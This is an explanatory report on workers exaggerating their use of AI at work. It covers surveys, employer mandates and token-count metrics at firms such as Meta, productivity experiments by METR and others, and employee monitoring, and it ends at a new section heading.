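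Shame is unlikely to explain all of that, because the list experiment let people admit to AI use without anyone knowing. Forgetting probably explains part of it. AI help appeared in only 1% of the submissions, and 13.5% of the 408 had used it on at least 2% of theirs. A worker who told her boss once, in the spring of last year, that AI had saved her an afternoon may also answer "no" in good faith. Indirect questions don't help people remember, so forgetting lowers the exaggeration figures in every kind of survey.

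Self-reports look more accurate in other comparisons, at least on how much people use AI. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 people with the donated ChatGPT logs of another 24. The two groups had similar session lengths and similar activity on a typical day, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week. But the survey group described paragraph-length requests far more often, while the logs contained many more one-line requests and a wider range of tasks. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, the result is only a rough indication.

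Studies of students had similar results. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that college students' answers broadly matched two published analyses of AI conversation logs, though neither analysis covered the same students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that self-reports and logs gave similar results for whether students used AI at all, but that students reported using it to draft and edit text less often than the logs showed. Because these students had no manager to impress, the results suggest that people can describe their AI use fairly well when nothing depends on their answers, but they don't show that workers do so when their jobs might be affected.

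Some errors raise a survey's figure and others lower it, so the result can look reasonable by accident. Suppose that 20% of genuine respondents have pretended to use AI, that only half of them admit it, and that 7% of the sample are bogus respondents who say yes to everything. The survey's figure would be 16%, the same as Howdy.com's, but nearly half of the yes answers would come from the bogus respondents.

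### What a sound survey would look like

A sound survey of exaggeration would use a random sample of employees, including those who never use AI, and its sponsor would publish the full questionnaire, the survey dates and every result. Such a sample is feasible. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, uses a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, of whom 64% use AI tools and only 20% use them frequently.

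Each question would cover one act, one listener and one period. In *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, the research group Epoch AI asks similarly specific questions about ordinary use: which AI services people used in the past seven days and how many messages they sent. A question about exaggeration might read: "In the past three months, have you told a manager that you used AI for a task when you did it without AI?" Overstated skill and overstated time savings would need separate questions.

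The researchers would ask some people directly and have the rest toss a coin. With 2,000 people in the direct group and 6,000 in the coin group, and a true share near a quarter, a difference of more than about three percentage points between the two groups' estimates would be unlikely to be chance. The combined sample of 8,000 would still be smaller than the German one.

Some volunteers would also let the researchers link their answers to their usage logs and to what they had told their managers. That would show whether people who claimed to use AI every day really did. Checking claims about time saved, like Maria's, would still require timed tasks.

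## Why would a worker exaggerate?

In 2025 and 2026, several large employers told their staff to use AI and began to track whether they did. An AI mandate is a formal or informal instruction to use AI. A usage metric is a count of logins, prompts or tokens (the small pieces of text used to measure and bill AI use). Either one gives workers a reason to look like keen users, whether or not AI helps them do their work.

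### Mandates and metrics at named companies

An early example came in April 2025, when Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published an internal memo that made routine use of AI a basic expectation of all staff. The memo added questions about AI to performance reviews and told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. Two months later, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, a senior Microsoft executive, had told managers that using AI was no longer optional and that they should consider employees' AI use when judging their performance. In early 2026, according to the Financial Times, the consultancy Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and planned to consider this in promotions. These reports are evidence of what the three firms wanted at the time, but companies can drop such rules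 quietly, and these may have changed since.

Meta is a better documented case because it reversed course within a year and reporters obtained several of the memos. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that their appraisals would cover "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Employees had to show evidence that AI improved their efficiency, creativity or problem-solving, according to the HR news site People Matters. Meta encouraged them to include examples in their 2025 self-evaluations, before AI-driven impact formally counted, and introduced an AI assistant to help them write up what AI had done for them. The policy was in full force by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Ratings also came to matter more often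 because Meta was moving to two reviews and two bonus payments a year, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026).

Meta counted employees' AI use as well as their "impact", which sounds like a measure of results. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial-news site Wallstreetcn, gives the background. In 2025 Meta made a game of AI adoption, tracking how much employees used the tools and encouraging them to use more. Early in 2026 it required engineers to work with AI and added token consumption to the hundreds of measures in its performance-management system. Some employees concluded that a high token count led to a good rating and began "tokenmaxxing", or running up their AI consumption to look good in the company's statistics, whether or not it helped their work. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly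 Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, recalls a New York Times column from March that described leaderboards and said Meta was "chastening" those who didn't use AI heavily.

Meta's leaders soon had doubts. In April the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned in a memo against using AI tools for their own sake, 龙 reports. In June a memo to about 6,000 employees estimated that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026. The same memo announced a system to track staff's AI spending live, set budgets and cap token spending, according to *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

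Meta changed its appraisal rule on 1 September. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company telling its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". The new guidance also drops "usage of AI" as a criterion and says that results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees disagree. Both sides could be right, because one measure among hundreds may have had almost no effect on anyone's rating, but an employee who can see a leaderboard and can't see how managers decide ratings will probably assume that the leaderboard counts.

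Some of the pressure at Meta remains. Pearl, citing Wired, writes that the company has been encouraging, but not requiring, staff to try an unreleased agent called Hatch, which uses more tokens than an ordinary chatbot. Amazon had a token leaderboard too, and Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats it as a warning to other employers.

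### How common mandates are

The highest figure for mandates comes from the Work AI Institute, the research arm of Glean, which sells AI software to companies. The Executive Brief's *UK workers lose 5.8 hours weekly botsitting* reports that 90% of the 1,500 UK "digital workers" the institute surveyed were required to use AI in their roles. But the article's headline says that 90% "now use AI", which could include people who use it by choice. If the survey did ask about a requirement, respondents may have counted anything from a clause in their contract to a manager's suggestion that everyone try it.

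Whichever it is, the figure can't be generalised to all workers. SHRM surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026, including people in hotels and restaurants. 47% said their organisation had implemented AI, and the same share said it hadn't. Even if every employer that had implemented AI required all its staff to use it, only about half of these workers would have to.

Pressure also comes from sources other than mandates. When SHRM asked where it came from, 38% named their organisation's leaders, 36% their direct managers and 37% themselves. Among mid-level workers, 44% named themselves. Only 15% reported that their workplace used negative consequences to encourage adoption.

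Managers more often convey expectations about AI in conversations about performance. Among workers who use AI, 36% told SHRM that their managers often or very often bring up AI's capabilities when discussing productivity expectations. The share was nearly three in five among directors and people above them. This is different from using AI to carry out appraisals, which nearly 40% of the UK workers said already happens. Whether a company uses AI to write appraisals doesn't determine whether it judges employees on their own AI use, for example by token count.

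### What a reward for AI use does

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

When token counts aren't rewarded, for example, a manager can learn something from them, because an engineer who gets a lot out of AI will usually use more tokens than one who never opens it. Once the count affects a bonus, the engineer has a reason to use more tokens without doing any more work, so the count rises and the manager learns less from it.

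The same reward can also produce plain lies. Suppose Daniel plans a warehouse's deliveries once a week. The job takes him 60 minutes by hand and 75 with AI, because he has to correct the AI's draft, and the finished plan is equally good either way. His appraisal gives credit for using AI. He has at least four options:

| What Daniel does | His time | Credit for using AI | What a usage log shows |
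|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand and says so | 60 minutes | No | No use |
| Uses AI | 75 minutes | Yes | Use |
| Works by hand and claims he used AI | 60 minutes | Yes, unless someone checks | No use |
| Works by hand, then pastes the plan into the AI assistant and ignores the reply | 62 minutes | Yes | Use |

Suppose Daniel would work up to 30 minutes longer each week to get the credit for using AI. Using AI takes him 15 minutes longer than working by hand, so he comes out 15 minutes ahead. Lying takes no extra time, but he risks being found out and may feel uncomfortable about it. He does better by lying if he would work less than 15 extra minutes to avoid that risk and discomfort; if he would work longer than that, he does better by using AI, even though it wastes a quarter of an hour. Working by hand and admitting it is the worst of the three options for him, unless lying bothers him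 a great deal. Two people with the same job and the same appraisal could easily choose differently, because one minds lying more or has a more inquisitive boss.

Now the company starts keeping usage logs. Lying becomes riskier, and Daniel would rather spend an extra 15 minutes a week than take that risk, so he starts using AI. The company's records are now accurate, but planning its deliveries takes 12 hours longer over 48 working weeks. Before the logs, his false claims added no working time to this task, though they did mislead the company about AI's role in it.

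Daniel may also notice that the fourth option lets him show use in the log without lying. A company that realises this might count tokens instead of logins, but then he can have an agent re-analyse last year's deliveries while he is at lunch. That takes him almost no effort, and the company pays for every token.

A reward for "AI-driven impact", like Meta's in early 2026, invites a different false claim, that AI saved time. If AI turned Daniel's 60-minute job into a 75-minute one, he gets credit for impact only if he says it took less than 60. As with Maria's ten minutes, his employer couldn't disprove this with a log, so checking logins may lead workers to exaggerate how much AI helps them instead of how much they use it.

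These problems don't arise when AI is faster. If it cut the plan to 45 minutes, Daniel would use it with or without the credit and would have no need to invent any use. The harm a reward does depends on how many tasks are like his, where AI doesn't save time, and on whether staff can do those tasks without AI and be no worse off.

### Does the evidence fit this account?

Meta's experience supports the part about wasteful use. The company tracked tokens, and some employees came to believe that a high count helped their rating. People used more tokens, and executives then wrote memos telling them not to. The spending figures are weak evidence of waste, though, because Meta's engineers were also using AI for a great deal of real work. According to 龙's account of the September memo, 93% of code changes were made with help from AI agents. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the spending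 came from employees inflating their token counts.

Meta is much weaker evidence for false claims, because tokenmaxxers did use AI and the logs recorded that use accurately. The most direct evidence connecting rewards with lying comes from the surveys, where Visier's Andrea Derler links mandates to putting on a show, as Goodhart's law would predict. But Visier surveyed its respondents only once, so its data can't establish which led to the other.

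This pattern has at least three possible explanations. Mandates may lead people to exaggerate. Exaggeration may also lead to mandates, if executives hear glowing reports from a few teams and conclude that everyone else needs a push. Or something else may produce both. For instance, technology companies might be quick to issue mandates and also employ many younger people, who admit to more exaggeration. A company could separate these explanations fairly cheaply by introducing a reward in a randomly chosen half of its offices, then comparing what staff in each half say about their AI use with what they do. Meta's rule change could also provide some evidence, though everyone there knows about it and the tools have been improving at the same time.

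SHRM's results by job level suggest that rewards aren't the whole story. Among directors and more senior staff, 70% said AI tools had raised performance expectations, compared with 35% of workers who manage nobody. If higher expectations were the main cause of exaggeration, senior staff should exaggerate most, but admitted exaggeration is highest among young workers, few of whom are directors. Entry-level and early-career staff report the most pressure to use AI, at 45%, so the two sets of results would be consistent if that pressure matters more than higher performance expectations. No survey here reports exaggeration by both age and rank, so this explanation can't be tested.

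### Fear, imitation and honest mistakes

Some workers may exaggerate because they fear losing their jobs, and they have some grounds for that fear. *Working with AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Only two of the companies had abolished jobs and laid people off because of automation, but five had removed employees who firmly resisted AI, according to AppSo's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. An employee who hears about one of those five companies has a good reason to say she uses AI, even if her own employer has never required it or checked usage logs. Former Meta staff have also alleged that the company tracked token use as a basis for layoffs, according to 何's *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that gives no supporting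 detail for the allegation.

But fear explains some kinds of exaggeration better than others. It gives people a reason to overstate how much they use AI and how skilled they are with it. Overstating how much it helps is riskier. If Daniel says AI now plans his deliveries in ten minutes instead of an hour, his manager may wonder how to use the time saved, or whether Daniel is still needed. Two thirds of the companies in the Anthropic interviews said they had reduced hiring because of AI, and one interviewee compared helping with an automation project to building one's own coffin. Someone who expects AI to replace them is safest saying that they are excellent with it and that their work is still essential. People have more reason to exaggerate the time saved if they want a bonus or think a reputation for speed will protect them.

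Exaggeration can spread by imitation, without any threat. Most of the workers who exaggerated in GCheck's survey believed that the practice was common in their industry. This belief matters even more on a leaderboard, where a worker's rank depends on everybody else's score. Suppose Daniel uses AI only where it helps and ranks third in a team of ten. If four colleagues below him start leaving agents running overnight and overtake him, he drops to seventh without having changed anything. He can accept the lower place, complain about his colleagues or start an agent of his own. Team meetings where everyone takes turns to say what AI did for them that week can create similar pressure, because it is hard to say "nothing much" after six enthusiastic answers.

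Honest overconfidence, the least blameworthy explanation, probably accounts for more of the inflated time savings than of the inflated skills. Most people in the SHRM and TD Bank surveys rated their own AI skill modestly. In SHRM's, 69% of the 4,065 people who had used AI at work rated it intermediate or lower. Time savings are easier to misjudge. The Executive Brief reports that UK workers in the Glean survey said AI saved them about 12 hours a week, and also that they spent 5.8 hours a week supervising it, restarting failed sessions and repairing its output. If the 12 hours don't already allow for that labour, the real saving is about 6.2 hours, roughly half of what they reported.

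A person can have several of these reasons at once. Daniel might overestimate honestly at first, notice that his manager likes the figure, and keep repeating it after he has begun to doubt it. A survey question about his motive would record his answer at only one point in that process, and he might not be able to say when he started lying.

### The employers' case for a push

Employers have a reasonable argument for mandates. A new tool often slows people down before it speeds them up, and many will give up during the slow period. Suppose Daniel has a weekly task that takes 60 minutes by hand. His first attempt with AI takes 75 minutes, and each later one takes three minutes less until he settles at 45. He loses a total of 45 minutes over the first five weeks, matches his old speed in the sixth, and has made up the lost time by the end of the eleventh. He then saves 15 minutes a week, or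 more than nine hours by the end of a 48-week year. If he judges the tool after three weeks, he knows only that he has lost 36 minutes.

He also has little to gain by persisting on his own. AppSo gives figures from the Anthropic interviews for the uses of AI whose benefits people could clearly describe. In 55% of these uses, the company got more or better output, and in 19% it had lower costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by relieving them of dull work, and 1% gave them more rest. These are shares of uses, so they don't show how large each benefit was. When workers put in the effort to learn and the company takes most of the gain, they are likely to learn less than the company would like. One firm in the interviews hoped its AI tool for approving documents would double its reviewers' productivity. Some reviewers got through a document in two minutes while others still took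 more than ten, and managers were considering gift cards to encourage speed.

SHRM asked workers which of the methods their workplaces had tried for promoting AI had worked. Monetary incentives came first at 64%, just ahead of repeated training sessions at 63% and competitions at 62%. These are opinions about what got colleagues engaged with AI, and a workplace full of tokenmaxxers would also look engaged. Money and competitions also tempt Daniel to fake his AI use. Training scored about the same and creates little or no such temptation.

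Meta's retreat from token counts doesn't prove that its original push was a mistake. Agents already help with 93% of code changes, so there are few holdouts left to persuade, and a measure that was useful for getting people started may no longer be needed. But AI coding tools improved so much over the same period that many engineers would surely have adopted them without being pushed.

The argument from learning holds only if people actually practise. If Daniel does the plan by hand and pastes it into the assistant afterwards, he can satisfy the mandate for a year and still be at the 75-minute stage. If using AI never gets any faster for his task, practice won't help him, and he will keep losing 12 hours a year to the mandate. The usage log would look much the same in all these cases.

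### Feeling watched

An employer who suspects workers of exaggerating their AI use may want to look more closely. Since October 2026, companies that pay for Claude Enterprise have been able to generate reports on how their teams use Claude. 何 describes charts of use, output and cost covering up to 28 days, and a list of obstacles employees run into. The reports also label unproductive sessions, for example as "personal or off-topic" or "no usable output". Anthropic says companies should use the reports to understand adoption and plan spending, not to judge individuals or make employment decisions. Some employees will almost certainly see them as a way for bosses to spy, as the headline of Wilkins (2026) does in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*.

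The following month Anthropic's own researchers raised the problem of surveillance. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (Cawley, 2026), in TechRadar, reports Anthropic as saying that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. The evidence is more modest. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026), a commentary by a consultant who runs workshops on Microsoft's AI assistant, says the relevant passage is about executives, who liked having more accurate feedback on their staff but worried about surveillance. One of them spoke of a "panopticon effect". The interviews were with a non-random sample of Anthropic's business customers, so they can't show how many workers feel watched.

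People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool* traces the panopticon to a factory. Samuel Bentham designed it so that one overseer could observe every worker from the centre, and his brother Jeremy adapted the plan for a prison. The people inside can't tell when someone is looking, so they behave as if someone always is. Heil thinks reports on AI use may have a similar effect. Participants in his workshops keep asking whether their boss can see what they type, and he suspects that people who are unsure will choose safer prompts and try fewer things. If he is right, close monitoring would work against the mandate it is supposed to support, because people learn a new tool largely by trying things that fail, and Daniel may have found out what the assistant can't do in a session labelled "no usable output".

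Some interviewees described very close supervision. A supervisor of a 12-person team that extracts data from documents said he starts each day with an AI-written report on everyone's speed and errors, and when someone slows down he can ask what happened in that hour. At another company, an AI agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of points and sent the results to a dashboard. The scores came from a two-year-old model and the managers didn't take them seriously, but the people being scored may not have known that. Not all of this monitoring involved Claude, and it measured the work itself more than the use of AI. An engineering executive concluded that employees now need to make their work legible to their managers' AI agents as well as to the managers. A worker could do that well by pasting a finished delivery plan into the assistant every week.

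## Does AI slow workers down?

Daniel loses time with AI only because his delivery plan takes 75 minutes with it and 60 by hand. If few real tasks are like his, Hale's phrase "even when it slows them down" describes a rare case, and most workers who tell a manager that AI saves them time are right. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI rarely slows people down over a whole week but still does on some tasks, and that workers often can't tell which.

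### The 2025 slowdown

The best-known evidence for a slowdown comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every job, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The jobs with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder. When the researchers used the forecasts to correct for this, the difference fell to 19%.

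That 19% was a slowdown, so a job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 when the programmer could use it. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

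Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' familiarity with the code also contributed to the slowdown, since it left AI little to add, as did the size of the projects and the amount of knowledge that nobody had written down. Some programmers found working with AI less effortful, which may have made the work feel shorter even though it took 19% longer, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

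The misjudgement is more relevant to exaggeration than the slowdown itself. A programmer in this trial who told his manager that AI had made him a fifth faster would have been wrong by about 40 percentage points, but he wouldn't have been lying. Surveys can detect only the slowdowns that workers notice, so he also wouldn't have told a pollster that he uses AI even when it slows him down.

### Experiments with newer tools

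The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of how AI affects speed, because the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Chance could explain either result, since the uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

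The real gain was probably larger, because the programmers kept the jobs best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some jobs that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand, in case the coin toss ruled AI out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each job had taken. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models do speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

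The same data suggest that programmers can partly predict where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A worker who can choose when to use AI should therefore do better than one who must use it for everything.

Coding agents can now finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. The estimate overstates the time saved, because nobody would have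 made all those changes by hand, but someone who does three working days' worth of coding in one day isn't losing time to AI.

A trial by the design-software company Figma may be a closer comparison for office workers who are told to use AI, because METR's programmers were free to ignore it. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) instructed half of their 100 participants to start each task by prompting Figma Make, the company's own AI tool, while the other half worked by hand. Among people who completed the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time on average.

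Most of that gain went to the 50 product managers, who plan digital products but use design software less. With AI they finished the three tasks almost 23 minutes (35%) faster, and many more of them completed the hardest one, building a comment panel that opens at a click. The 50 professional designers did that task nearly eight minutes faster with AI, but it gave them no clear benefit on the simple edits. Changing a screen to dark colours took them 81 seconds longer with AI and adding a menu item took 70 seconds less, and both differences could be due to chance. Figma has an interest in showing that its tool saves time, which makes the weak result for designers easier to believe.

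The designers' results fit an older pattern. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on how people fit AI into their work, summarises earlier field studies in which AI improved workers' performance on tasks it could handle and harmed it on tasks it couldn't, while workers struggled to tell which were which. Better models can handle more tasks, but they haven't made it any easier to tell which ones.

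In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used Microsoft's records to follow tens of thousands of its engineers from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise. If their hours and the size of each change stayed the same, the engineers spent about 19% less time on each change (1 / 1.24 = 0.81). But nobody assigned the agents at random, and Microsoft sells one of the two agents studied.

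### What work logs can show

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring how employees use their computers, has far more data on ordinary office work. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Their time in e-mail rose by 104%, in chat and messaging by 145% and in business-management software by 94%, and it did not fall in any category. IT Brief UK reports that these users worked at 376 companies and that the increases ranged from 27% to 346%.

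A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the increases. Suppose an employee is promoted in March, gets twice as much e-mail and starts using AI to cope with it. Her logs would show her e-mail doubling around the time she adopted AI, but the promotion caused both. A busy season or a merger could have the same effect on a whole company. Comparing adopters with colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't adopted AI, over the same dates, would remove some of these influences, and giving out AI licences at random would remove more.

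The increases are also too large to apply to the whole working day. If time in every category grew by at least 27%, a workday of 8 hours 44 minutes would grow to about 11 hours. Yet across all the employees ActivTrak monitors, the average workday got nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, while the share using AI rose from 53% to 80%. The figures could have risen without anyone working longer if adopters moved work that ActivTrak doesn't record, such as telephone calls, into software, or if some had joined their companies partway through the first 180 days and so had less time on record.

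Even a real increase in time spent wouldn't necessarily mean slower work. If Maria spends 25 minutes a day writing ten e-mails without AI and 51 minutes writing 30 with it, her e-mail time has risen by 104%, but each e-mail takes her about a third less time, though the extra 20 may not be needed. The same caution applies to the headline claim in Moore (2026), *The goal can't simply be AI usage*, that AI users work up to 90 extra minutes a day. They may work longer because they are slower or because they have taken on more.

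ActivTrak's later figures look more favourable to AI but have a similar weakness. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) covers 120,620 users and reports that those who used AI logged 17 more productive minutes a day than those who didn't. The heaviest AI users had a workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users, which Altemus takes as a sign of efficiency. But the heaviest users were only 2% of the workforce and may have different jobs. None of these logs record how long a given task takes with and without AI.

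### How many hours do workers say they save?

When surveys ask about time saved, few workers say AI slows them down. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Only 3% said AI had made their work take longer, and 10% said it had saved no time (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). A quarter had saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and another 15% more than that.

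That 3% is compatible with WalkMe's 50.2% because WalkMe counted anyone who had ever lost time on a job by using AI, while the Census Bureau asked about AI's net effect on time over one week.

Other surveys report larger savings, and several of their sponsors have a stake in AI. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey that Newport discussed, which Glean's Work AI Institute produced. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets in 2026. Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science* in September 2026 for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Universities have also run surveys. LSE reported its results in *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025), and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Northeastern University.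 *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the results of a national tracker.

| Source | Who answered | Time they said AI saved |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US workers who used AI in the past week | One to two hours a week for the middle respondent |
| Nordqvist | US adults aged 18 to 64, May 2026 | 2.2% of all work hours |
| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 US workers, summer 2026 | At least one hour a week for 33% of workers, at least eight for 9% |
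| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 US and UK scientists | Nearly seven hours a week on average |
| LSE | Nearly 3,000 workers worldwide | 7.5 hours a week on average |
| BCG | White-collar staff without managerial duties who use AI regularly | At least a full workday a week for 42% |
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia | About 11 hours a week |

The tracker's 2.2% is a share of everyone's hours, but only 45.2% of the people surveyed used generative AI for work. Divided among those users alone, the saving is nearly 5% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. That is close to the Census Bureau's result and less than a fifth of Glean's.

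Part of the difference comes from who answered. Glean surveyed only people who do most of their work on a computer, and its sample leaned towards senior staff and technology companies. A few heavy users can also raise an average. In the Northeastern survey, which used an opt-in sample, the 9% of workers who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. So an average saving of seven hours is compatible with the typical worker saving one or two.

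Part of it may also come from how people estimate. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, from February to April, how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate for speed was a threefold increase, while the median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious.

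### Where the saved time goes

Kemp's findings for Gallup suggest that AI does save time on searching and writing, two common activities that frequent users report spending less time on. But a worker can lose that time learning to use AI, checking its output, fixing other people's AI-made work, or doing jobs she would once have left undone.

Hinds and colleagues quantified the first two. They call the work of making AI usable "botsitting" and found that it took workers 6.4 hours a week. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving AI background information, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging. Cleaning up and switching between tools took the rest. Workers also said that 36% of their AI sessions failed, and they had to restart or substantially redo the work. In BCG's survey, 47% of respondents said they spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself.

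Glean's respondents spent 37% of their AI time on botsitting, which implies that they used AI for about 17 hours a week. They spent another 27%, or about 4.7 hours, learning the tools and building agents. Together these activities took 11.1 hours a week, almost exactly the time that workers said they had saved. The average worker therefore gained nothing that week if the reported 11 hours left out both activities, but gained the full 11 hours if respondents had already subtracted them. People could have answered either way, and the true saving may lie in between, because some of the learning saves time later and some of the checking would have been necessary for work done by hand.

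Some of the checking falls to colleagues. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves others to repair it. Suppose Daniel produces his delivery plan in 15 minutes instead of an hour by sending off AI's draft unread. A dispatcher then spends 50 minutes finding and fixing two routes that no lorry can drive. Daniel can truthfully say he saved 45 minutes, but he and the dispatcher have lost five minutes overall.

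Such repairs are common in Glean's survey, but it doesn't show that they take up much of the week. In the month before the survey, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work, and one repair took about 20 minutes. Clean-up and switching between tools averaged only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week, though workers may not have counted time spent on a colleague's bad draft as their own AI time. Among those who use AI for at least half of their work, 17% clean up every day, at 23 minutes a time, or nearly two hours a week.

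In software, the extra work for colleagues looks larger. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that Faros AI, an engineering-data company, collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code grew several times faster than those gains, as did bugs per developer. A programmer's honest report that she is faster may therefore not show how fast her team is.

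Extra work can use up the remaining savings. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. If it takes her one hour instead of 20, she may report saving 19 hours. But she wouldn't have built it without AI, so she has lost an hour of her working week. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of employed people who use it at work and created new ones for 21%.

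Employers also add work. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers whose colleagues almost all use AI said their employer had expected more from them since AI arrived, compared with 25% of workers in places where only a few people use it. In a survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to have helped them think of experiments faster than they could run them. A scientist with a growing backlog may feel further behind even though she isn't working more slowly.

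### Where a slowdown is still plausible

In late 2026, AI writes working code, drafts letters, finds information and summarises documents quickly and well, so it is unlikely to slow those tasks down for anyone who knows the tools. A slowdown is most plausible on short jobs that an experienced person already does fast. If writing a prompt and checking the answer take six minutes, AI can't save time on a five-minute edit. When Figma's designers changed the colours of a screen, they were close to the point where AI saves no time.

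Checking can also cancel the gain on longer jobs if it takes nearly as long as doing the work. This happens with Maria's summary of overdue invoices, because she has to compare every figure in the draft with the accounts. The gain is likely to disappear too on jobs that depend on information AI can't reach. In Glean's survey, 53% of respondents said their AI systems can't access critical information they need for their work, so they have to supply it themselves or correct the guesses.

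People who are new to AI may lose time for a while too. In the Northeastern survey, 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. Training may explain the gap, or employers may train the people whose jobs suit AI best.

The Census Bureau's figure of 3% probably understates the share of AI users who lose time over a week, given how badly METR's programmers misjudged their own speed. If everyone who reported saving nothing or less than an hour had overestimated by an hour, the share would be 38%. That is an extreme assumption, and some people may underestimate what they save. But small errors in people's estimates could change the share a lot, and nobody could correct them without timing the work.

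Workers who notice that AI slows them down on a task can normally stop using it for that task. An AI mandate or a usage metric takes away some of that freedom, as Daniel's appraisal does. Hale's phrase therefore fits best when an experienced worker has many quick, familiar tasks and a manager who counts how often she uses AI.

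## Why do other workers hide their AI use?

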